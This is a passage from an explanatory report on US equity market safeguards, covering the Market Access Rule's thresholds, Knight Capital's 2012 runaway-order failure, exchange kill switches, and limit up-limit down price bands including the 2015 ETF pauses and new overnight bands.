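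The rule does cover the shares that traded at absurd prices that afternoon, but a simple price check could still have failed. When the best remaining offer to buy was a stub quote of a penny, an order to sell at a penny matched the quoted price. To catch that order, the check must compare it with an older price, such as the last trade before the collapse.

Capital thresholds might make a crash worse. Suppose a market maker is allowed to hold up to $50 million of shares and has already bought $45 million during a fall. Its systems will reject any order that would add more than $5 million. This protects the market maker but removes a buyer when buyers are scarce, much as the automatic pauses did on 6 May. The firms that have bought the most reach their limits first. The 2014 guidance lets a firm raise a threshold after reaching it, but someone has to decide to do so, and the worst of the Flash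 Crash lasted only minutes.

### What the checks cost

The SEC accepted that the rule would slow orders, reduce liquidity (how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price) and raise trading costs. It also accepted that some small firms might merge, leaving customers with less choice. It thought ending naked access was worth these drawbacks.

The SEC estimated that complying with the rule would cost an average broker-dealer about $83,000 initially and then $82,000 a year. For all 1,375 firms, this came to $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year after that. The estimate assumed that 95% of the firms would only have to upgrade existing systems, which would take about two weeks.

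Broker-dealers gave much higher figures. Pershing expected the technology to cost between $500,000 and $1 million a year, and Wedbush expected more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its own figure was an average and that most firms already complied or nearly did.

That reply looked weaker the following June. Three industry groups asked for more time because many broker-dealers did not yet have the credit and capital controls that the rule required. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) moved the deadline for those controls from 14 July to 30 November. The SEC's original estimate was probably too low, since credit thresholds are central to the rule and the SEC agreed that they might not be widespread. Still, the groups had an obvious interest in a delay, and "many" could mean a minority of the 1,375 firms.

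Other objections were about speed. The American Bar Association's securities committee warned that the delay would make some small firms' trading programs useless. Fortis, a clearing bank, said requiring checks independent of the customer "could destroy the business model" of some arrangements. Jane Street, a trading firm, argued that small broker-dealers needed sponsored access to compete with larger ones, which could afford their own fast connections and qualified for exchanges' volume discounts.

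The SEC answered, correctly, that the ban applied to all broker-dealers, large and small, but it could still hurt small trading firms more. A large firm can register as a broker-dealer, join the exchanges and run the checks inside its own fast systems, while a small one must send its orders through another company's checks and wait for the result. The SEC itself expected that higher costs for sponsored access would lead some customers to become exchange members.

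The rule may have benefited firms that had already avoided naked access, because they had been paying for checks while their rivals saved the money.

### Who decides how tight the limits are

The rule requires thresholds to be "appropriate" and controls to be "reasonably designed", but it sets no numerical limits, and each broker-dealer decides what these terms mean for its own business. The SEC left this open because customers differ too much for one number to suit them all. Twenty identical orders in a second probably mean a fault if they come from a private investor, but they may be normal for a high-frequency trader.

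This flexibility still lets broker-dealers compete for customers by loosening their checks. They can no longer skip the checks, but they can set limits so high that they never block a customer's orders. A $10 million threshold would stop the faulty program in the SEC's example early. A $1 billion threshold would let it run for the full two minutes and send all $720 million of its orders, and the broker-dealer could still tell an examiner that it had a credit threshold.

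A broker-dealer has its own reason to be careful, because it may have to pay if its customer can't. But this reason weakens once a loss would exceed the firm's capital. If a firm has $50 million of capital, a loss of $50 million ruins it, and so does a loss of $500 million. Its owners have little to gain from limiting the larger loss to $50 million, although other firms would have to bear the difference.

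In the 2014 guidance, SEC staff tried to make very loose limits harder to defend. According to Mondaq, they left the amount to the firm's "reasonable business judgment" but said the firm should be able to explain why it chose the threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits its risk, and how it checks that the amount is still suitable. A $1 billion threshold would be hard to justify for a customer that normally trades $5 million a day.

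The staff also allowed a firm to raise a threshold after a customer hits it, provided that the firm follows its procedures and records the reason. Some flexibility is necessary, because a customer may have a legitimate reason to trade unusually large amounts on a busy day. But although the customer's program can't override the limit, a customer whose orders are being rejected can press the broker-dealer to raise it, and could take its business elsewhere if the broker-dealer refuses.

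FINRA was still finding problems more than a decade later, and its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a section on the Market Access Rule. According to the compliance website FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, some firms had set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds and had not documented why they considered them reasonable. The consultancy ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* adds that firms should match their pre-trade controls to their type of business and record any changes they make to limits during the day.

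These findings show that firms' freedom to set limits remains a weak point, but not how many firms abuse it. Missing records make abuse harder to measure, because a high limit may reflect a customer's real needs or a wish to keep that customer happy, and an examiner can't easily tell which without a written reason.

Exchanges could end this competition by setting the limits themselves. Several large broker-dealers, including J.P. Morgan and Deutsche Bank, suggested that exchanges run some of the checks, such as those for mistaken orders. Every order on an exchange would then go through the same checks, and a customer could not avoid them by changing broker-dealers. But an exchange sees only the orders sent to it and does not know how much a customer can afford to lose. Exchanges also compete for orders, so they too might be tempted to set loose limits. The SEC encouraged exchanges to offer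 checks but left the main responsibility with broker-dealers.

The SEC's arrangement works best when the broker-dealer and the trader are separate companies, because the broker-dealer can refuse the trader's orders. When a broker-dealer trades for itself, the same company writes the trading program, sets its limits and certifies that they are adequate. The rule lets these firms largely police themselves, subject to examination by regulators, although the SEC would not let customers do so. Knight Capital was in this position on 1 August 2012, eight months after the last part of the rule took effect.

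## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012, and the kill switches that followed

Knight Capital was a broker-dealer that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in its software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Most of what is known about the failure comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

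### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

The fault was in SMARS, Knight's program for splitting customers' parent orders into child orders and sending them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could use a service the NYSE was about to launch for private investors' orders. To mark orders for the service, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. The new code was meant to replace the Power Peg code.

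In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. A "yes" now sent the order to the new service on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg originally used a counter to determine when to stop. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program buys them 100 at a time. The counter adds 100 after each purchase, and the program stops when the total reaches 1,000. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. The old code no longer had a running total, so it would keep buying 100 shares at a time after the tenth purchase, for as long as it ran.

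On average, each of the 212 customer orders led to almost 19,000 trades totaling 1.9 million shares. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 75 stocks, Knight made up more than 20% of the trading and helped move the price by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it made up more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

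Even so, most of these moves were too small to trigger the safeguards that regulators had added after the Flash Crash. The Industry Working Group (2012), a committee of exchanges, trading firms and clearing organizations, told the SEC that prices had not moved far enough for single-stock trading halts to stop the trading in time. The rules on clearly erroneous trades provided no way to reverse it either.

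### Why Knight's own controls did not stop it

Most of Knight's checks on orders came before SMARS. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so they passed. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison would have exposed the fault as soon as the program bought more than the customer wanted.

Knight capped the price of each order at 9.5% away from the best price available when the customer's order arrived. But the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were. The cap would not have helped much anyway, because the program could have bought any number of shares while the price stayed within it.

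The unwanted shares piled up in what Knight called the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million position limit. At a steady pace, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, exceeding the limit in less than a second. This did not block any orders, because Knight had not connected the limit to a system that could reject them.

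Exceeding the limit did not even trigger a warning, because PMON, the tool Knight used to monitor its positions, recorded trades after they had happened and sent no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to know them already, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Senior staff did notice a large position building up in the 33 Account at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed positions from several sources.

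Knight had not built an automatic stop for SMARS, although it was capable of doing so. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut themselves down when they passed a limit on profit and loss.

Staff also missed an early warning. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

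Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept sending orders. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is often a sensible repair when a fault appears just after an update. But those servers also held the old Power Peg code, and orders with the reused flag were still arriving, so the seven servers that had been working correctly developed the same fault as the eighth.

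To make that repair, the team needed a correct theory of what was wrong. Disconnecting SMARS would have worked without one.

### A workable rule, badly implemented

Under the Market Access Rule, Knight should already have had a capital threshold that blocked orders automatically. If the positions grew steadily, even a generous firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped SMARS in about three and a half minutes. Knight's failure is therefore poor evidence against such limits and much better evidence that a firm can wrongly believe it has a working one.

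Knight's compliance department had led a review of the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were adequate. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

Knight had another chance to find the gap in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery plans, one of its market-making desks kept using the test data when real trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the yearly certification the rule requires. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

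The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. That is less than 3% of the firm's trading loss. Its shares fell by three-quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the trading firm GETCO, which helped to rescue it, merged with it the next year.

Competitive pressure is a poor explanation for this failure, because Knight was risking its own money and had good reason to connect the $2 million limit to an automated control. Binding every firm to the same rule does not help if one of them has overlooked a check. Someone has to test the control to catch that, for example by feeding faulty orders into a copy of the system and seeing whether it blocks them.

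### What an earlier stop would have saved

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss grew at a constant rate, stopping SMARS sooner would have had these results:

| Time of the stop | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| After 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| After 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million |
| After 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | None |

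The constant rate is a simplification, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got out of its positions. A large position usually costs more per share to sell than a small one, and the failed repair increased the number of faulty servers partway through. Both suggest that the loss grew faster toward the end, so an early stop would have saved more than the table shows. If the loss grew with the square of the time, a stop after ten minutes would have left a loss of $23 million. If most of the damage happened just after the opening, however, the table overstates the savings.

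A stop within ten minutes was plausible. The NYSE detected the faulty trading within a few minutes, according to a letter to the SEC from the trading firm Citadel (2014), but had no kill switch to stop it. The trading continued for more than 30 minutes afterward.

### How a kill switch works

The simplest trigger for a kill switch is a person who decides that something is wrong. At an SEC roundtable in October 2012, Citadel's Jamil Nazarali suggested that exchanges give each firm a separate connection or web page for cancelling its open orders, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012). The separate connection matters because the firm's usual one may run through the system that has failed.

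The other kind of trigger is a threshold. The Industry Working Group proposed that each exchange track a broker-dealer's "Peak Net Notional Exposure", which adds up the value of its net position in each stock, whether long or short. If a firm buys 100 shares at $10 and sells 40 of them, it has $600 of exposure. If it also sells short 100 shares of another stock at $5 and buys back 20, that adds $400, for a total of $1,000.

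Short positions need to add to the total instead of reducing it. Knight's purchases and short sales came to $6.65 billion together, but they nearly balanced, so subtracting one from the other would have left only $350 million.

This measure still misses some faults. Suppose a program repeatedly buys 100 shares at $10.02 and sells them at $10.00. It loses $2 each time, but its exposure returns to zero, so it could do this a million times without reaching a threshold. A limit on trading volume would catch it, and the group was also considering such triggers.

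An exchange can also monitor only the trades that take place on it. If Knight's trading had been spread evenly over four exchanges, each with a limit of $500 million, none would have stopped it for about thirteen and a half minutes, and by then its total exposure would have been $2 billion. The group suggested that an exchange could tell the others when it had halted a firm, and that the industry study a single control at the clearing agencies, which handle trades from all markets.

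NASDAQ's *Proposed Rule Change to Add a Risk Management Tool* (2014) describes a switch of this kind. The firm sets a limit for each identifier it trades under and can change that limit during the day. The exchange emails the firm when its completed trades reach 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit. Once the trades exceed the limit, the exchange blocks new orders under that identifier and cancels the open ones, except for auction orders in the minutes when its rules forbid cancellation. To resume trading, the firm has to contact the exchange and explain what triggered the switch and why it is safe to resume.

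The emails would be of little use in a failure as fast as Knight's. With a limit of $100 million and all its trading on one exchange, Knight would have reached the limit about 20 seconds after the first email and about two seconds after the last. Only the automatic block could have stopped the trading in time. The emails help with slower faults, and with firms that need to raise their limit on a busy day.

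Cancelling open orders is a separate step from blocking new ones. If a firm only cuts its connection, its orders can stay in the order book and continue to trade. GETCO (2012) therefore recommended that firms consider an exchange feature that cancels a firm's orders whenever its connection drops. It also recommended that firms use "drop copies", reports of completed trades that exchanges send over a separate connection. A firm can compare these with its own records to check whether its systems are trading more than they should.

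A kill switch does not close the positions a firm already holds. If a switch had stopped Knight after ten minutes, the firm would still have had to close roughly $1.5 billion of positions, and prices could have moved against it while it did so.

### Who should decide to stop

The speakers at the October 2012 roundtable agreed that kill switches were a good idea but not on how to build them, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be best. The speakers agreed that simplicity mattered but also wanted several layers of thresholds and time for a firm to explain itself before anyone cut it off.

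The retail broker TD Ameritrade was the main critic of automatic switches. It argued in a letter to the SEC that cutting all of a firm's connections would shut down its business with no chance of recovering reasonably quickly, and that automatic switches could do more harm than manual ones (TD Ameritrade, 2012). Its chief technology officer, Lou Steinberg, preferred a "human discussion" when an exchange noticed unusual trading, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012). He said an automatic shut-off could destabilize the market.

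Whether it is worth discussing an alarm before stopping trading depends on how fast the fault loses money and how often the alarm is false. Suppose each unnecessary stop costs a firm and its customers $2 million, and people need ten minutes to discuss an alarm. At Knight's rate of loss, waiting ten minutes during a real fault costs $102 million. An automatic stop is then better even if only one alarm in 50 is real, because the 49 false ones cost $98 million. If an unnecessary stop costs $20 million, about one alarm in six has to be real for an automatic stop to be better.

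Most faults are much slower than Knight's, though. If a fault loses $100,000 a minute, ten minutes of discussion costs $1 million, which is less than an unnecessary stop would cost. This is a reason to leave small anomalies to people and reserve the automatic stop for positions growing too fast for anyone to discuss.

Another objection is that stopping a program can leave a firm with unhedged positions, meaning positions with no offsetting trades to protect it from price changes. Suppose a market maker sells a customer $5 million of an index fund, planning to buy the underlying shares a moment later. If the switch triggers first, the firm can't buy the shares, and a 2% rise in the market would lose it $100,000.

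That risk is real, but it is usually much smaller than the danger of letting a serious fault continue. Knight lost $100,000 in less than a second. Even a firm with $500 million unhedged would lose only $10 million in a 2% move, about as much as Knight lost in a minute.

A more selective switch can reduce the risk further. The NYSE's tools let a firm divide its trading into groups and block one group while the others continue, according to an exchange filing in the Federal Register (2013). The firm could stop a faulty program and still hedge through another part of its business. Limiting a blocked firm to orders that shrink its positions could also block hedges, because an exchange can't easily recognize them. If a firm has sold an index fund, for example, the shares it buys as protection look like new positions.

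Stopping a firm also removes its offers to buy and sell, which could matter a great deal when the firm handles a tenth of the market's trading. But unlike the market makers' automatic pauses in the Flash Crash, a kill switch responds to one firm's own trading. A fault at Knight would not have shut down its rivals, so they could have continued to trade with its customers. Rivals would be less able to fill the gap in a crash, when many firms could reach their limits together.

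One speaker at the roundtable said that whether to stop processing orders was a "commercial" decision for each firm. Schapiro disagreed, because the decision also affects the integrity of the market and confidence in it. Knight's case supports her, since other investors traded at distorted prices in dozens of stocks.

### Optional switches and Regulation SCI

In September 2012 the exchanges recommended thresholds that would be mandatory for all their broker-dealer members, but the kill switches they introduced were optional. BATS and Direct Edge, two of the newer exchanges, had theirs by November 2012. The NYSE followed in December 2013, and Nasdaq planned to start in March 2014.

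The filing in the Federal Register mentions a worry raised at the roundtable that firms would be reluctant to cut themselves off and would set thresholds too high to work when needed. The NYSE responded by letting each firm choose whether to use the tools and where to set the limits. This made the tools easier to accept but did not address the worry. A firm that has neglected its own controls, as Knight had, is also unlikely to take much care over an optional one at the exchange.

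Citadel wanted the SEC to go further and require exchanges to run their own kill switches, with clear authority to stop any trading that looked mistaken and was likely to do serious harm. An exchange is well placed to do this because it can compare many firms' trading, but it knows less than each firm does about why that firm is trading, so it is more likely to stop a legitimate strategy by mistake.

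Futures brokers seem to have adopted kill switches largely voluntarily. In an industry survey covered by Markets Media, all the brokers that responded had a kill switch or some other way to stop orders. But firms with poor controls may have been less likely to respond, and a switch is not enough if nobody knows when to use it. The European Union, by contrast, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill function.

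When the SEC proposed Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) in March 2013, it asked whether it should require kill switches, and Citadel suggested that the final rule do so. The rule adopted in November 2014 requires exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger alternative trading systems to keep their technology reliable and secure, test it, and report serious problems to the SEC, but it does not require kill switches.

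Regulation SCI does not cover broker-dealers' own order routers, so it would not have applied to SMARS. In March 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest broker-dealers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Market Access Rule, which Knight's staff had believed they were following, therefore remained the main federal rule on such systems.

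## Limit up-limit down: price bands for individual stocks

Limit up-limit down is the US rule that sets price bands for individual stocks. The bands block trades outside a moving price range, no matter which firm sent the orders.

### From halts to bands

The bands replaced a simpler safeguard introduced after the Flash Crash. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges stopped trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In September it extended the trial to the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, and to a list of exchange-traded products, which are mostly ETFs. The halts later covered nearly all listed shares.

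These halts came only after a trade had happened at the bad price. If a mistaken sell order in a $50 stock used up the higher offers to buy on one exchange and traded at $44, that 12% drop stopped trading everywhere for five minutes, even if everyone else still valued the stock at $50. Mistaken trades often set off such halts. The exchange could cancel the trade afterwards, but the halt had already kept everyone else from trading.

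With a band, the same order does less damage. If the lowest permitted price is $47.50, the order trades down to that price and the rest waits. Nobody sells at $44, and trading can continue as soon as new buyers arrive. The band also prevents orders from trading against stub quotes at a penny.

But a band alone would keep a stock's price from adjusting when its value had really changed. If a company announces a disaster and its shares are now worth $30, nobody will pay $47.50. The exchanges therefore combined the bands with a trading pause, so that the price can adjust when the cause is more than an error or a brief shortage of buyers. They proposed the plan in April 2011, and the first bands took effect as a pilot on 8 April 2013, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

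### How the bands work

Two data processors, which combine prices from all the exchanges, calculate the bands. They start from a reference price, the average price of a stock's eligible trades over the previous five minutes. The day's first reference price is the opening price on the exchange that lists the stock, or the previous day's closing price if the stock opens without a trade.

The processors keep recalculating the average but adopt a new reference price only if it differs from the current one by at least 1%. Each new reference price stays in effect for at least 30 seconds, according to an SEC notice. Without these two conditions, the band would shift slightly with almost every trade.

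The width of the band depends on the stock's previous closing price, its tier and the time of day. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000 and the more heavily traded exchange-traded products, except those that use leverage to multiply an index's daily moves. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives these percentages, which apply above and below the reference price:

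| Previous close | Tier 1 until 3:35 p.m. | Tier 1 from 3:35 to 4:00 | Tier 2 until 3:35 p.m. | Tier 2 from 3:35 to 4:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | Double | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | Double |

A Tier 1 stock that has traded at $50 all morning has a band from $47.50 to $52.50. If a large seller starts pushing the price down steadily at 11:00 and it reaches $47.50 a minute later, the five-minute average is still about $49.75, because the stock spent four of those minutes at $50. That is only 0.5% below the $50 reference price, so the band has not moved.

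The lowest offer to sell is now $47.50, the lower edge of the band. The highest offer to buy is $47.20, which is below the band, so nobody may trade at that price. The stock is in a limit state, which can last up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50, or the sellers cancel, the limit state ends and trading continues as before.

Suppose 20,000 shares are on offer at $47.50 and buyers take only 12,000. At 11:01:15 the primary exchange declares a five-minute pause, and every other venue stops trading the stock too. Traders can look for news and send new orders during the pause. The primary exchange then holds a reopening auction, which matches those orders at a single price. If that price is $46, it becomes the new reference price and the band moves to between $43.70 and $48.30. If buyers decide the fall was a mistake, the auction might settle at $49.80 instead, and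 the band returns almost to where it was.

A stock can also have one side of its market outside the band without entering a limit state. If the highest offer to buy is $47.20 and the lowest offer to sell is $48, the buyers' price is too low to trade, but the sellers' price has not fallen to the edge of the band. This "straddle state" does not start the 15-second clock, and the primary exchange can choose whether to pause trading in the stock.

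A broker-dealer's price check can miss a program that lowers the price by 1% with each order, but the five-minute average can catch it. If the program starts at $50 and sends its orders in quick succession, the band blocks the sixth order, which would have to trade at about $47.07.

A slower fall does not trigger the bands. If a stock drops 1% a minute, its price stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The reference price can lag that average by up to 1%, so the price never gets 5% below the reference price. After half an hour the stock has gone from $50 to about $37 without entering a limit state. The bands give people time to react to a fall but do not limit how far the price can eventually drop.

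All exchanges and private venues must follow the same bands, so traders can't avoid a band by sending their orders elsewhere, as they could with the NYSE's slowdowns on 6 May 2010. An exchange also can't attract customers by offering a wider band.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

The first severe test of the bands came on Monday, 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-mini had fallen 5%, the most its rules then allowed, before the US share market opened. SPY, the S&P 500 ETF, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 it was down 7.8%, and by 9:40 it had risen back above its opening price.

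Between 9:30 and 9:45, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below their previous close. Trading volume in the largest companies was more than five times normal, while the number of shares on offer near the best prices was down more than 70%. For exchange-traded products, that number was down more than 90%, according to the SEC staff's summary, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprinted.

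The bands led to 1,278 trading pauses that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while 80% of such products had none.

Most of the pauses came while prices were recovering. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) counted 773 pauses at the upper band and 505 at the lower one. Nadig's *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* (2015) likewise reported that 60% of pauses came as prices rose from their lows. For example, a fund worth $50 that reopened at $35 with a 10% band could trade no higher than $38.50. If each reopening auction settled at the edge of the previous band, the fund would pause at $38.50, about $42 and about $47 before it could trade at $50. The three pauses would take at least 15 minutes, and anyone who sold in that time would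 have received less than the fund was worth.

The bands also did little to protect the stocks of some of the biggest companies. Six of the 41 largest fell more than 20% below their previous close soon after they opened, and trading paused in only one of them. This was probably because the bands were centered on the opening price and, until 9:45, were twice as wide as usual. A stock that opened 12% down could fall another 10% before reaching its band, leaving it almost 21% below the previous close.

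### Why ETFs were hit hardest

An ETF normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because arbitrageurs buy the fund when it trades below that value and sell the shares. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them.

Suppose a fund holds equal dollar amounts of ten stocks and is worth $50 at their latest prices. Five of the stocks then pause, and each might reopen up to 20% lower, so the fund could be worth anything from $45 to $50. A market maker can't sell the paused shares to protect itself, so it offers to buy the fund only at $45 or less. With a 10% band, $45 is also the fund's lower limit. A few impatient sellers are then enough to pause the fund, even if none of the stocks it holds has lost any value.

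Late openings caused the same uncertainty. The NYSE opened some of its stocks partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed, and by 9:45 it had opened 86%.

But missing share prices can't be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews reported that a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time. Conversely, WisdomTree's *ETFs Reflecting on August 24 One Year On* reports that the company's fund of Japanese shares traded normally that morning, even though the Japanese market was closed.

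According to WisdomTree, traders could estimate the value of the Japanese shares from their closing prices, but repeated pauses left them unsure where a US share would next trade. WisdomTree sells ETFs, so it had reason to blame the pauses rather than the funds. Still, the comparison suggests that an orderly close does less harm than trading that keeps stopping and starting.

Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the ETF pauses came from a surge in trading and a withdrawal of offers to trade. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, and frequently traded funds were less likely to. This fits a simpler account in which investors rushed to sell broad market funds while market makers pulled back. Paused shares may have been one of several reasons they pulled back.

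The late openings also affected the market-wide circuit breaker, whose lowest threshold was a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The official index used prices from each stock's primary exchange, so a stock that the NYSE had not yet opened counted at Friday's close. The index therefore showed a fall of at most 5.2% and never triggered the circuit breaker, even though the shares that SPY held had fallen 8% at actual trading prices.

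### How the exchanges changed the plan

In August 2015, the plan did not require exchanges to reopen stocks in the same way. The ICI, the fund industry's trade association, argued that this lack of coordination may have added to the volatility. If one exchange resumes trading while another is still collecting orders, the first trades happen with only some of the buyers and sellers present.

In November 2017 the exchanges changed how trading resumes after a pause in two ways. First, nobody can trade a paused stock until its primary exchange has held a reopening auction, which gathers the orders in one place. Second, if those orders would produce a price outside a permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range, repeatedly if necessary. A fund that paused at $35 can therefore return to $50 in one long pause instead of several short ones.

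An earlier fix dealt with stocks that open without a trade. Their first reference price used to be the midpoint between the offers to buy and sell. If a rarely traded $20 stock had one offer to buy at $10 and another to sell at $90, the midpoint was $50, and a 10% band around it blocked any trade near $20. Since 2016 the processors have used the previous closing price instead, and the number of pauses dropped significantly after the change.

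Another problem arose at 9:45, when the bands narrowed to their normal width after being twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading. A stock trading 7% above its reference price went from inside the band to outside it, although its price had not moved. More than 21% of all limit states and pauses happened in the next five minutes, which make up just over 1% of the trading day.

In 2019 the SEC made the plan permanent and let the exchanges use normal bands from the opening onward. Using their data, the exchanges estimated that the change in bands could raise the number of stocks entering a limit state in the first 15 minutes from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, but they expected a smaller increase because traders would adjust their quotes. The SEC accepted more interruptions in return for fewer trades at wrong prices. It approved the change before anyone could test the exchanges' prediction but asked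 for a later analysis.

Exchanges could still cancel some trades made inside a band, because they sometimes treated a price as obviously wrong after a smaller move than the band allowed. SIFMA asked the SEC to let all such trades stand, which would give buyers more certainty when prices are falling.

### A missed opening and wrong bands

The bands depend on an opening price from the primary exchange and on the processors' arithmetic, and both have failed.

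On 24 January 2023 the NYSE did not hold opening auctions for many of its stocks. The exchange blamed a manual error involving its backup system. The stocks went straight into ordinary trading without an auction price. Within minutes, some large companies' share prices swung sharply and trading in them paused. The NYSE later canceled many of the trades.

Bands can't fully make up for a missing opening price, because they must then be set around some other price. If the processors use the day's first trades and those trades are mispriced, the band is wrong too. A stock worth $50 whose first trades average $44 would get a 5% band from $41.80 to $46.20, which would block trades at $50.

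On 3 June 2024, after a software problem, the processor for NYSE-listed stocks calculated and published incorrect price bands, and dozens of stocks paused. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which cost more than $600,000 each, briefly appeared to have lost over 99% of their value.

A drawback of having one calculation for the whole market is that every exchange has to obey a published band, even if it is wrong. When Knight Capital's position limit failed to stop its orders, by contrast, the fault was in one firm's systems. An exchange could compare each new band with its own recent trades and ignore one that was obviously wrong, but if other exchanges followed that band, the same stock would trade in one place and not in another. It would be better for the processor to make this check before it publishes the band.

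### Whether the bands work

Most of the evidence compares trading under the bands with earlier periods. The exchanges counted the days on which they had to cancel at least six trades in the same stock. Such days were rarer under the bands than under the 2010 halts or before the halts existed. The SEC's economists also found that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the halts, though this result depended on the method.

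These comparisons can't fully separate the effects of the bands and of market conditions, since a calmer market would also produce fewer swings and cancellations. There is more direct evidence on limit states, over 90% of which ended in less than five seconds, according to two analyses, one by the exchanges and one by SEC economists. In those cases, buyers or sellers were available and the band only had to hold the price briefly.

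One less favorable analysis found that Tier 2 securities had more pauses and more canceled trades under the bands than under the halts. The SEC replied that the data predated the 2016 fix for stocks that open without a trade, and said this might explain the results. A band around the wrong price can pause a stock that is trading normally and also let bad trades through.

The latest figures from the LULD Plan Operating Committee show 97,195 limit states in 2025, up 29% from 2024, and 10,763 pauses, up 22%. About one limit state in nine led to a pause. The roughly 1,000 large companies in Tier 1 together had only about two pauses every five trading days. Smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more made up 41% of securities but about 65% of pauses.

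The committee concluded that the bands need no adjustment. Its figures support this only weakly, because they mainly count how often the bands took effect and do not show whether they helped. A better test would compare each stock's price at the start of a pause with its price ten minutes after reopening. If prices usually bounced back, the pauses probably protected sellers from temporary drops, but if prices usually kept falling, the pauses mostly delayed their sales.

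The committee's members represent the exchanges and FINRA, so the operators of the bands also judge them. In 2019 the ICI, SIFMA and the exchange IEX asked the SEC to add outside experts, arguing that such committees would then be better informed and less influenced by conflicts of interest. The SEC said this was outside the scope of the decision before it. But the SEC does not always accept the exchanges' view of how wide the bands should be. In September 2024 it rejected a 2023 proposal by the LULD Plan's participants to move nearly all exchange-traded products into Tier 1, which has narrower bands.

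### Bands for overnight trading

The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Several exchanges now have permission to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, and overnight trading on exchanges is due to begin in December 2026. Some private venues already offer overnight trading, which has few buyers and sellers, and they use fixed bands of 20%.

On 5 August 2026 the SEC approved similar bands for all venues between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the bands will use two reference prices, the official close and the last trade of standard size as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit will be 20% below the lower of these prices, and the upper limit will be 20% above the higher one.

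If a stock closes at $50 and falls to $44 by 7:45 p.m. on bad news, its overnight band runs from $35.20 to $60. During the day, the same stock might have a band of $47.50 to $52.50. The overnight band also stays fixed until 4:00 a.m., while the daytime band follows a five-minute average, which would be of little use for a stock that may trade only once an hour overnight.

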